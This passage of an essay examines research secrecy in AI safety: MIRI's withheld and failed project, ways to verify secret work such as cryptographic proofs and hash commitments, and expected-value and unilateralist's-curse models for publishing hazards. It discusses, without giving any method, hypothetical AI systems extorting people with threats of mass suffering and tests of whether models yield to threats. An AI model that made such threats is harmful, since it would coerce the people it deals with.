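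Larks relied mainly on track records, but noted that they favour established organisations. Larks thought that new groups should get most of their money from people who know them well. MIRI's record included logical induction, but a record is a good guide only to similar work, and MIRI's earlier successes were mostly in published mathematics. By 2019, a significant portion of its work was in Haskell, a programming language (MIRI, 2019). Logical induction was evidence that MIRI had talented people, but weak evidence that a different kind of project would succeed.

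Donors also could not judge MIRI's unpublished research by the work it still published. MIRI (2020) warned that this work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

The supporter who had teased Larks relied on broader evidence. He had read a lot of what MIRI's leaders had written about AI, found it sensible, and expected them to be sensible in areas he understood less well. That is a reasonable way to choose whom to trust, but someone can be right about why a problem matters and still have a poor plan for solving it.

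Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Open Philanthropy had done something like this with logical induction in 2016. The arrangement helps small donors only if they know that a reader exists and what the reader concluded. Larks wrote that if MIRI had such readers in 2018, it was keeping them secret. Such readers may also judge the research too favorably, since a group usually shares its secrets with people who already think well of it.

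Private briefings have a similar weakness. The people giving them choose what to cover, and a donor who has promised secrecy can't ask a rival expert whether the claims are right. Even if the briefing convinces her, she can't tell other donors why. MIRI's staff were generous with their time when Larks asked about their work, but Larks still found MIRI's secrecy policy "very awkward to deal with".

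Larks also considered funding only people whose moral code donors understood and trusted, but didn't think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. Honesty wouldn't be enough anyway, because honest researchers can misjudge their own progress.

### What became of MIRI's withheld research

MIRI started its new research directions in 2017. Soares later said the part that had excited him most was an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the methods behind modern machine learning. Outsiders knew the general aims and got a progress report about once a year.

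| Year | What MIRI told the public about the new research | Raised in that year's fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | It had begun, and MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers | $2.5 million |
| 2018 | Most results would stay internal | $947,000 |
| 2019 | Progress was slower than expected but steady | $601,000 |
| 2020 | It had "largely failed" | No fundraiser |

MIRI added eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, and a ninth was about to bring the research team to 20. It spent around $6 million in 2019, more than it had projected a year earlier, and slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, when it also had to relocate staff because of the pandemic. These totals cover all of MIRI's work, and outsiders can't tell how much went to the withheld research.

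Secrecy probably cost MIRI some donations. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that several donors either disagreed with the secrecy policy or felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other charities. But it also lists seven other possible reasons for the shortfall, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and whether a few large donors happened to give.

Large institutions more than made up the difference. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy provided more than two thirds of the total. MIRI didn't say whether either institution had read any of the withheld research.

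In December 2019, Soares reported that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and expected better results before too long. A MIRI supporter said this reassured him, because without such reports he would have feared learning years later that MIRI had gradually realised the research was doomed. Larks gave the report little weight, arguing that organisations differ more in how positively they describe their progress than in how much progress they make.

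A year later, Soares announced that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed, though he still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different research.

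For about three years, outsiders had little to go on except Soares's impressions, and his 2019 prediction was wrong. His main evidence of progress was that he felt less confused each week, which can also happen to someone who is getting better at thinking about the wrong question. An outside reader might have noticed if that was happening, or might have been just as hopeful. There is no evidence in this record that Soares hid a failure he already knew about, and he was frank once he gave up.

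The project might have failed even if MIRI had conducted it openly. According to the supporter, few people had checked MIRI's work closely even when it was public. Those who had, such as Wei Dai and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, mostly said they didn't see why it would work. More comments like that might have persuaded MIRI to stop sooner, but MIRI wouldn't have learned from them how to succeed.

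The failure also doesn't show that the withheld work was harmless, since a project can fail to make AI safer and still produce a technique that makes AI more capable. That seems less likely here, because AI has since advanced through the kind of machine learning that Soares was trying to do without. Still, nobody outside MIRI can check, and another group with a similar plan can't find out what MIRI tried.

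Even a successful result could stay hidden from outsiders. Soares said he had solved the problem of tiling agents in 2018, which is roughly the problem of how an AI could justify trusting a successor that reasons as well as it does. MIRI (2018) called his paper "forthcoming", but it isn't among the main write-ups that MIRI listed in 2019 or 2020.

As far as outsiders can tell, little of the failed project was decision theory, and MIRI published some decision theory in the same years. Its 2020 list includes Abram Demski's argument against causal decision theory. Demski also turned away from updateless decision theory around the end of 2018, for reasons he discussed with Kokotajlo. He thought Kokotajlo's essay on commitment races captured a good part of them. The case shows how hard it is to judge secret research from a capable institute, but not that hidden work on decision theory tends to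 fail.

### The exchange in 2025

MIRI (2024) reported that it had scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. It then turned mostly to warning the public and policymakers about advanced AI. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone considering the appeal asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours they had taken, what kinds of projects they were, whether they were still running and whether they had led to anything. It could give costs for the other projects.

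A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI published no such list because it wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason. The employee also quoted a colleague's joke about being on a salary because wages are for people who can show the value of an hour's work. In the employee's view, donors who preferred to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

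The questioner replied that other charities change their plans often and still account for past projects, and asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and which had failed. The employee counted the older, published research on agents and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as clear successes. The employee called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". Those dates don't quite match those of the project that Soares had given up on by the end of 2020. The employee may have meant that project's last phase, the attempt to rescue it, or something else, and an outsider can't tell which.

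The employee could well be right about the bet. A project with a 10% chance of producing something extremely valuable may be worth several million dollars, even though it will usually fail. But results alone are a slow way to tell good bets from bad ones. Ten such projects would have a 35% chance of all failing. If each had only a 1% chance of success, that figure would be 90%. Ten failures in a row would therefore favour the 1% estimate over the 10% estimate by only about 2.6 to 1. A donor would learn more from the costs and from the odds that MIRI gave each project at the start. The employee thought that MIRI's staff were "pretty calibrated" in estimating such odds, and donors could check this if MIRI published the estimates along with the outcomes.

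MIRI's 2025 fundraiser is little evidence of what donors think of secrecy, because by then they were mainly paying for public advocacy. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about $3.4 million raised by the deadline, including $1.6 million in matching funds. Soon afterwards, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

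### A secret that others could check

Anthropic and OpenAI are hiding more about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026 than MIRI hid about its project. They have not disclosed even the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders still have good reason to believe the weaknesses are real, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has vouched for them.

Martin reports that the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, referred questions about who had made it to the US National Security Agency. He didn't say whether British experts had reproduced the result, so the agency's confirmation may rest on American checks. Even so, he risked his agency's reputation on a claim that other governments' cryptographers may eventually be able to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic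 say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that eight technology companies, including the two that made the discoveries, backed the American call to replace vulnerable encryption.

Cryptographers can check such claims because they agree on what counts as breaking a system. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so the attacker can share the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers keys and forges signatures.

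An attacker can prove a break like this without handing over the code. The checker creates a new pair of keys, gives the attacker only the public one, and chooses a message for the attacker to sign. If the signature is valid, the attack works, and the checker has learned almost nothing about how. A lucky guess is implausible, since a guess at a 128-bit key is right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

Some attacks reduce the number of steps needed to break a system but still need too many for anyone to run them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* gives a result on the AES encryption standard as an example. The December weaknesses may be of this kind, since everyone involved says they pose no immediate threat. Even then, a cryptographer who reads the work privately has a definite question to answer, which is whether the new attack needs fewer steps than the best one already known. A computer-checked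 proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

Cryptographers also have people they can ask to assess new attacks. In November 2026, researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group for this purpose in response to rumours that AI had broken encryption, according to Otto (2026), *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* says the group has 21 cryptographers, who will also advise on how to disclose attacks.

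The public still had a confusing few weeks. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, recounts that in November Anthropic privately shared a separate set of findings about the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards, and that about ten days of rumours made the situation seem catastrophic. Anthropic published those findings at the end of the month, so outsiders could then check them.

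### Why decision theory has no comparable test

Suppose a researcher says privately that she has found an argument by which a future AI could extort anyone who understands the argument. She can't demonstrate this on a volunteer, because the AI doesn't exist. The volunteer might become frightened, but that wouldn't show that the extortion would work.

A funder could ask experts to read the argument in confidence, but their verdict would depend heavily on which experts the funder chose. In the survey of philosophers, 73% of decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and many of them would presumably reject an argument that assumes it is rational to take one. A panel of three of those decision theorists, picked at random, would have a two-boxing majority more than 80% of the time. A panel from MIRI would almost certainly lean the other way, so someone who hears only the verdict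 may learn more about how the funder chose the panel than about the argument.

When cryptographers disagree about whether a scheme is secure, one working attack settles the question. Decision theorists still disagree about which box to take in the case of the bomb in the left-hand box, even though they have studied it publicly.

Claims about existing AI systems are easier to test. If someone says that a secret method makes language models give in to threats, a referee could try it on several models in a bargaining game and publish only the winnings, alongside those from ordinary threats. Only the referee would need to see the method. A good score would show that the method works on those models in that game. It wouldn't show that the method would work on a superintelligence, but it would give a funder better evidence than the claimant's word.

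### What researchers can reveal without the idea

The easiest things to publish are each project's hours, costs and staff numbers, similar to what the questioner asked of MIRI. An auditor could check these figures without understanding decision theory. Donors could see what they are paying for and, after some years, how much of the spending led to anything public, though not whether the work is any good.

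Researchers can also name the problem they are working on, so that outsiders can judge whether it matters and whether someone has already solved it. Sometimes this reveals nothing new. For example, a group could say it was studying how AI systems can avoid ruinous commitments, because Kokotajlo already described that problem in 2019.

Precise results give away more than vague ones. Google's announcement about its secret quantum circuits gave other researchers a target, and PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that they reproduced the circuits and improved on them. Gidney calls secrets "contagious". The circuits share parts such as adders and multipliers with many harmless ones, so a paper on a better multiplier could reveal part of the attack. Decision theorists might have the same problem, since an idea about threats is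 often also an idea about bargaining.

Open Philanthropy published reviewers' verdicts on MIRI's public papers in 2016, and a funder can do the same for secret work by cutting any passage that reveals the idea. Donors also need to know how many reviewers there were, because a group could quote only the favorable verdicts. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of liking a worthless idea, there is a 67% chance that at least one will like it. The safest arrangement is for the funder to choose the reviewers and promise in advance to publish every verdict.

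The method of checking should be public even when the work isn't. Trail of Bits could find bugs in the software behind Google's proof because that software was public. Outsiders could not have found a similar weakness in a private review.

A researcher can also prove that she had an idea by a certain date without showing it to anyone. She adds a long random number to the text, puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and posts the string. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the text or find a different text that produces the same string. Without the random number, other people could guess a short text like "the project will fail" and check whether it produces the string. If she later publishes the text and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she hasn't changed a word.

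These dated commitments would let a careful researcher claim credit for an idea later, so she would lose less by staying silent. They don't show that the idea is good, and a string she never explains could come from any text. She could also post a hundred strings and reveal only the few texts that turned out well. Numbering the strings and promising to reveal every text would prevent that.

MIRI could have used such a list for its forecasts. In 2017 it could have posted a string for its estimate of the chance that the new research would work, and revealed the estimate in 2020. One forecast would show very little, but a few dozen would show whether its staff are as well calibrated as the employee believed.

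A promise to release the work after a fixed time gives researchers a reason not to exaggerate, because they know people will eventually read it. A group might agree to publish after ten years unless an outside reader finds the idea is still dangerous. Such a promise doesn't help a funder who has to judge a new group this year, but it does let the funder judge an older group by the once-secret work it has since released.

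If no end date is set, a secret can last through neglect. Larks knew of something that MIRI decided in 2010 not to publish, for reasons similar to those behind the 2018 policy. As far as Larks knew, MIRI still hadn't released it eight years later, and might have forgotten about it.

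## Weighing disclosure against silence, and the options in between

A researcher with a possibly dangerous idea must decide what to do with it long before a funder asks about it. The obvious rule is to publish if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. This rule is crude, but it helps show where people disagree about secrecy.

### A rule for one idea

Let B be the benefit of publishing, p the chance that the hazard is real, and H the harm it would do. Let k be how much publishing raises the chance of that harm if the hazard is real. The researcher should publish if B is greater than p × k × H.

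Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10, k is 0.1 and H is 10,000. Publishing a real hazard would then cause 1,000 units of expected harm, so the threshold for p is 10/1,000, or 1%. If p is 0.5%, the expected harm is 5 and she should publish the idea. If p is 2%, the expected harm is 20 and she should withhold it.

k is low if other people would find the idea anyway. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, note that he was right. Suppose three other groups each have a 50% chance of publishing the same idea soon. The chance that none of them does is 12.5%, so k can't be much more than 0.125.

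But if others are about to publish, the researcher also adds less by publishing first, so B falls too. A low k favours publication only if the harm falls by more than the benefit. That could happen when the people who would misuse an idea already know it but the people who could defend against that misuse don't.

B should also include the harm secrecy would do, such as mistakes that nobody catches and newcomers who can't take part. If that harm comes to 5, B rises to 15 and the threshold for p rises to 1.5%.

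Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suspect that most disputes about publishing AI research come down to different beliefs about how bad misuse would be and whether restricting a result would prevent it. People also disagree about whether much more dangerous results are coming soon, which the rule leaves out. If they are, researchers may benefit from practising careful procedures on results that don't need them.

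Whittlestone and Ovadya also quote the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, which calls it prudent to restrict access when misuse would endanger the public and "has a high probability of occurrence". No claimed hazard to the public in decision theory comes close to that standard. But the standard seems to require too high a probability. If a paper had a 2% chance of helping someone kill a great many people, most of us would want its author to hold it back.

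### Enormous harms and tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky claimed that nobody could benefit from reading Roko's post, which sets B at zero. Publication is then wrong for any p above zero, so he could call the argument's probability irrelevant. But the probability matters if B is even slightly positive. If B is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, publication is wrong only when p is above one in 100,000.

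Leaving H unlimited has the same effect as setting B to zero. If B is 10, k is 0.1 and p is one in a trillion, the rule still forbids publication once H exceeds 100 trillion. Someone who can always imagine more victims, or longer torture, can use the rule to forbid publishing anything.

Yudkowsky had described this problem himself, in *Pascal's Mugging*. He pointed out that the stakes in a short story can grow much faster than its length. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated powers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion levels high. A story about that many victims is hardly longer than a story about 7.6 trillion, so a method that bases a story's probability on its length won't make it much less likely.

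*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal values happy days without limit, so however much he doubts the mugger, there is a promise large enough to outweigh the doubt.

Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to justify that choice without accepting something else that seems wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and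 the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something big enough.
- A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

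The same problem arises for bad outcomes, which are the ones that matter for information hazards. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more years of it. The natural way to avoid this is to put a limit on how bad suffering can get, but Beckstead and Thomas find that especially hard to believe, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem to matter less after many others.

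If people ignore every probability below some cut-off, say one in a million, then whether they ignore a danger can depend on how finely they divide it. Yudkowsky feared a class of unknown variants of Roko's argument. If there were ten variants, each with a 0.5-in-a-million chance of being real, each would fall below the cut-off, but the chance that at least one was real would be about five in a million.

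Critics of secrecy can point out that silence also carries tiny chances of enormous harm. This is a better reply than just saying that it is silly to worry about tiny probabilities. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's offer if there are many similar rewards he might get by keeping his wallet, even though nobody has drawn his attention to them.

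The same reasoning applies to withheld research. Suppose there is some chance that publishing an idea would prevent a disaster as large as the one it might cause. When H is enormous, the ordinary benefit of 10 is negligible, and H cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison. The decision then depends on whether publication is more likely to cause a disaster or prevent one.

Disclosing the problem of Kokotajlo's commitment races looks more likely to prevent harm than to cause it, since developers can't take precautions against a problem they haven't heard of. Disclosing a detailed new method of extortion is probably more likely to cause harm than to prevent it. We can only guess which is more likely for a variant of Roko's argument that nobody has found yet.

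The rule seems trustworthy when the harm is limited and there is some evidence for p, even if p is only 1%. When p is a guess that could as easily be one in a billion as one in a trillion, the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, however large H is. A hazard like that may justify a small precaution, such as talking to a sceptical colleague before publishing, but it is a poor reason to keep research secret for years.

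### What closed review is worth

The rule covers only publishing and staying silent, but the researcher can also show the idea to someone she trusts. Suppose again that p is 2%, so that under the rule she should withhold the idea. A perfect reviewer would find it harmless 98% of the time, and the researcher could then publish it and gain 10, for an average gain of 9.8. If the chance that the reviewer leaks the idea is 0.1%, the expected harm from a leak is 0.001 × 20, or 0.02. The expected gain from asking is therefore almost 500 times the expected harm.

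Review also helps when publishing is the right choice under the rule. If p is 0.5%, publishing without review is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. A perfect reviewer would stop the rare real hazard and raise the average to almost 10.

Any reviewer can make mistakes, though. The table assumes that p is 2%, that the reviewer is as likely to misjudge a harmless idea as a dangerous one, and that the researcher follows the verdict. Publishing a real hazard does 990 units of net harm, which is 1,000 units of harm less 10 of benefit.

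| Reviewer's error rate | Gain from harmless ideas published | Loss from real hazards published | Net value after leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 33% | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 9.9 | −5.0 |

When H is 10,000, a reviewer who is wrong one time in five is still well worth asking. The reviewer has to be more accurate as H rises, and at 100,000 review is worth nothing once the error rate reaches about 5%. If H has no limit, no fallible reviewer is accurate enough, so a researcher who believes H is unlimited will refuse a review that would help nearly everyone else.

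A 0.1% chance of a leak is optimistic when more than one or two people know the secret. When Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote its secrecy policy, it worked out how quickly the risk grows. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that everyone does. At 95% each, the chance that everyone does falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%.

With those figures, telling all 30 people could do more harm than the review is worth. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance of a leak is 79% and the expected harm is almost 16. With five reviewers at 99% each, the chance of a leak is about 5% and the expected harm is about 1. Asking a few people is therefore usually sensible, but telling a whole organisation may not be.

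The calculation changes a little if the idea harms whoever learns it, as acausal extortion supposedly does. The reviewers are then exposed even if nobody leaks anything. If publication would bring the idea to 10,000 readers and each would bear an equal share of the expected harm of 20, five reviewers would together bear 0.01. That is tiny compared with 9.8, but they would bear it for other people's benefit, so the researcher should tell them what kind of risk it is and let them refuse.

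### When anyone can publish, or anyone can veto

Several people often know the same idea, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone is unbiased and acts on their own judgement of what is best for all, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

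In one model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus an independent random error. Suppose the act would do one unit of net harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit. A single person would wrongly think the act worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

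Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can block something, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. In Norse myth, for example, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld.

Suppose five people each judge an idea, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can publish, a harmful idea gets out unless all five judge it correctly, which happens 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time. If any one of them can veto publication, the group blocks a harmless idea 41% of the time. The table compares these rules with two others, using the earlier numbers with p at 2% and leaving out leaks.

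| Who decides | Harmful idea gets out | Harmless idea stays secret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Any of the five can publish | 41% | almost never | 1.7 |
| Any of the five can veto | almost never | 41% | 5.8 |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.5 |

A majority vote is by far the best of these when the hazard is unlikely. If p were 50%, the veto would be worth 2.9 and the majority vote only 0.7, because even rare mistakes about a dangerous idea would then do a lot of harm. A veto therefore makes more sense for pathogen genomes than for most ideas in decision theory. A veto's mistakes are also easier to correct, since the group can still publish later, but only if someone raises the question again.

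The majority does well here only because the five people make independent mistakes. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a religion whose followers, 90% of the population, all take their views from one guru, so anything the guru favours looks like a consensus. Decision theory for AI is a small field in which many people learned from the same few writers, so a researcher who consults five colleagues at one institute may get only one or two independent opinions.

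People can allow for the curse without holding a vote. In an auction for something of uncertain value, a sensible bidder offers less than she thinks it is worth, because she will usually win only if she has overestimated it. Similarly, a researcher can demand stronger evidence of benefit before publishing. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary about as much as people's estimates err. If two people can act, each should do so only if she estimates the value at 0.54 or more. If four people can act, the threshold rises to 1.

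*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues against treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action for every agent. The curse affects people who don't allow for it, but people can also correct for it twice, by demanding stronger evidence and also giving everyone a veto.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest another rule that needs no communication, which is to act only if you believe most of those who could act would approve. This suits information hazards because asking for opinions can mean sharing the idea, which may be the act in dispute. But people must then guess each other's views, and they tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

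Someone who is the only person to know an idea can be wrong about it, but the unilateralist's curse becomes relevant only when others have found the idea independently and kept quiet. Their silence is some evidence that the idea is dangerous, though they may just have thought it wasn't worth writing up.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored majority opinion. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people already conform too readily, out of loyalty or fear of punishment, so a general principle of conformity would mainly slow progress. A commenter replied that people should think independently but act together. That works well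 for most decisions, but it is harder to follow with a withheld idea, because people can't think about it independently until someone shares it.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks that institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

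Some ideas in decision theory are like the malaria drug. A theorem about threats does no harm until someone builds it into an AI system and deploys it, and developers can test the system first. But acausal extortion is supposed to work on people as soon as they understand it, so no later stage could catch the mistake of disclosing it.

### The argument for talking openly

In December 2025, Kat Woods argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should talk openly about AI systems that might threaten extreme suffering to achieve their goals. The forum's *S-risk* defines an s-risk as a risk that involves creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Some people who work on these risks avoid discussing such threats because they fear giving a future AI ideas.

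The post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* makes three main arguments, each of which bears on a different part of the rule. One is that such threats wouldn't work on most people, which lowers p. A president told that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would suffer unless he obeyed would dismiss the speaker as crazy. Even a philosopher who cared about simulated beings would respond to ordinary threats against family, career or reputation, so an extorter would have little reason to use exotic ones.

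Woods also argues that secrecy can't keep the idea from a superintelligence, because it will have read the whole internet and people have threatened each other with eternal torment for thousands of years. This argument lowers k. The third argument, about B, is that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve a complicated problem, and Woods doesn't want to stake the future on the judgement of a few researchers.

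The argument about k is the strongest, but it applies only to the general idea of threatening whatever people care about most. It doesn't show that a superintelligence, or a weaker system built before one, would already know a specific method for making such a threat credible. The stakes also matter, because if H were 10 million instead of 10,000, k would have to be 0.0001 instead of 0.1 to keep the threshold at 1%. A k that small seems plausible for the general idea, which is ancient, but much less plausible for a new technique.

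The claim about presidents is less convincing when both sides are AI systems. An AI bargaining for people who care about digital minds might take a threat against such minds seriously, and couldn't ignore it just because it sounded odd.

A commenter wanted this post taken down unless its author had first consulted more worried people in private. The commenter thought that the arguments had some merit but weren't new, that it was unclear whether more openness would do good or harm, and that people should stay about as cautious as they were.

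Woods had consulted people and remained unconvinced that the post should be withheld. But avoiding the unilateralist's curse also requires knowing how many of them thought it should be published, because the model describes optimists who publish when nobody has convinced them not to.

However, the commenter's procedure gives worried people a large say over a post that contained no method of extortion. Asking Woods to take the post down until more people had commented would have nearly given the worried people a veto.

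### Comparing the options

Researchers have several options between publishing everything and permanent silence that avoid some of the costs of secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that researchers can vary what they release, when and to whom.

| Option | Cost of secrecy that it avoids | Problem that remains | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | All of them | Real hazards spread | Old ideas, and new ones with a low expected harm |
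| Careful framing | Nearly all of them | It doesn't stop deliberate misuse | Ideas that frighten readers |
| Delay with a fixed end | Permanent loss of criticism; reputations nobody can ever check | Outsiders have to wait | Weaknesses that someone can fix in the meantime |
| Review by peers from several organisations | Much of the lost criticism; some false claims of importance | Newcomers stay outside; a reviewer may leak | Ideas whose danger is uncertain |
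| Tiered labels | Secrecy about everything when only some projects need it | The top tier has all the usual costs | Groups with many projects |
| Permanent silence | None | All of them | Severe hazards that others are unlikely to find |

Researchers should carefully frame almost anything they publish about threats, because doing so takes little effort. It helps frightened readers, whose distress is the best-supported concern, and critics can still examine the full argument.

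Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time. In computer security, researchers often tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they publish. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make AI models give in to threats, and p is 2%. If a year's delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9 but lets developers prevent three quarters of the harm, the expected harm falls from 20 to 5, and she should wait the year and then publish. A delay doesn't help anyone protect human readers from an argument, so for acausal extortion it mainly gives the author time to reconsider.

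Peer review across organisations does the most to reduce both kinds of mistake, since reviewers who work in different places are less likely to make the same errors. In decision theory, they should also come from different schools of thought, so that the choice of reviewers doesn't decide the outcome. Reviewers who disagree about which theory is right can still agree on a narrower question, such as whether a threat would work against an AI that followed a particular theory.

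A researcher can share an idea in stages, telling three people, then ten, and stopping if anyone finds a real danger. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the idea, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three people and 10% with ten.

None of this helps a student who doesn't know anyone to ask. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* proposes a hotline where newcomers could text a trusted person to ask whether something is hazardous and where they may discuss it. It also suggests a secure forum for approved members only. Decision theorists could easily copy the hotline, and it would make newcomers less dependent on personal connections. A closed forum would bring more people into the discussion, but somebody would still have to decide whom to admit.

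Conjecture's policy, for example, labels each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Members may share a private project with named groups, such as another research organisation, and a public one with anybody. One coordinator has access to everything and can notice when two secret projects overlap. Conjecture published the policy partly to let others hold the company to account.

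Conjecture's policy covers only research that might make AI more capable, and explicitly excludes ideas that would just be embarrassing. Decision theorists would benefit from a similar limit, since people can otherwise call an idea hazardous when they mean that it sounds strange. The rest of the policy would be harder for them to copy. Conjecture admits that single ideas are very hard to track, so it labels whole projects and collections of code where it can. A new argument about threats may be only a paragraph long and come up in casual conversation, so there may be no project or code to label.

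Under Conjecture's rules, making a project secret is also much easier than making it public. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. To publish a private project, the company needs the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If each of a project's five members wrongly objects 10% of the time, the members' votes alone would block 41% of harmless projects. The outside review is a good idea, but it would help more if a majority of the members could send a project to it.

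Conjecture also prefers that people discuss secret projects aloud rather than in writing, which reduces leaks but leaves less to review or publish later. Its policy acknowledges that secrecy can take an emotional toll and suggests, without guaranteeing it, that nobody work only on secret projects. The policy also states that access to a secret is no sign of status and that a junior engineer may know things a senior one doesn't. Secrets will still bring some status, but granting access according to a project's needs probably reduces it.

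Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep discoveries to themselves. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, some researchers praised its caution, while others called the decision futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya think such decisions would be more legitimate if they followed an established process with clear rules about who decides. Such a process would also make a small institute's decision to withhold a theorem about extortion more legitimate.

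Even a decision to withhold an idea permanently needs an occasional review, because the numbers in the rule change. Other people may publish the idea, which lowers k, or developers may learn to build AI systems that resist the threat, which lowers H. An author who withheld an idea when she put p at 2% may lower her estimate to 0.2% five years later, after a test on new models, and under the same rule she should then publish.
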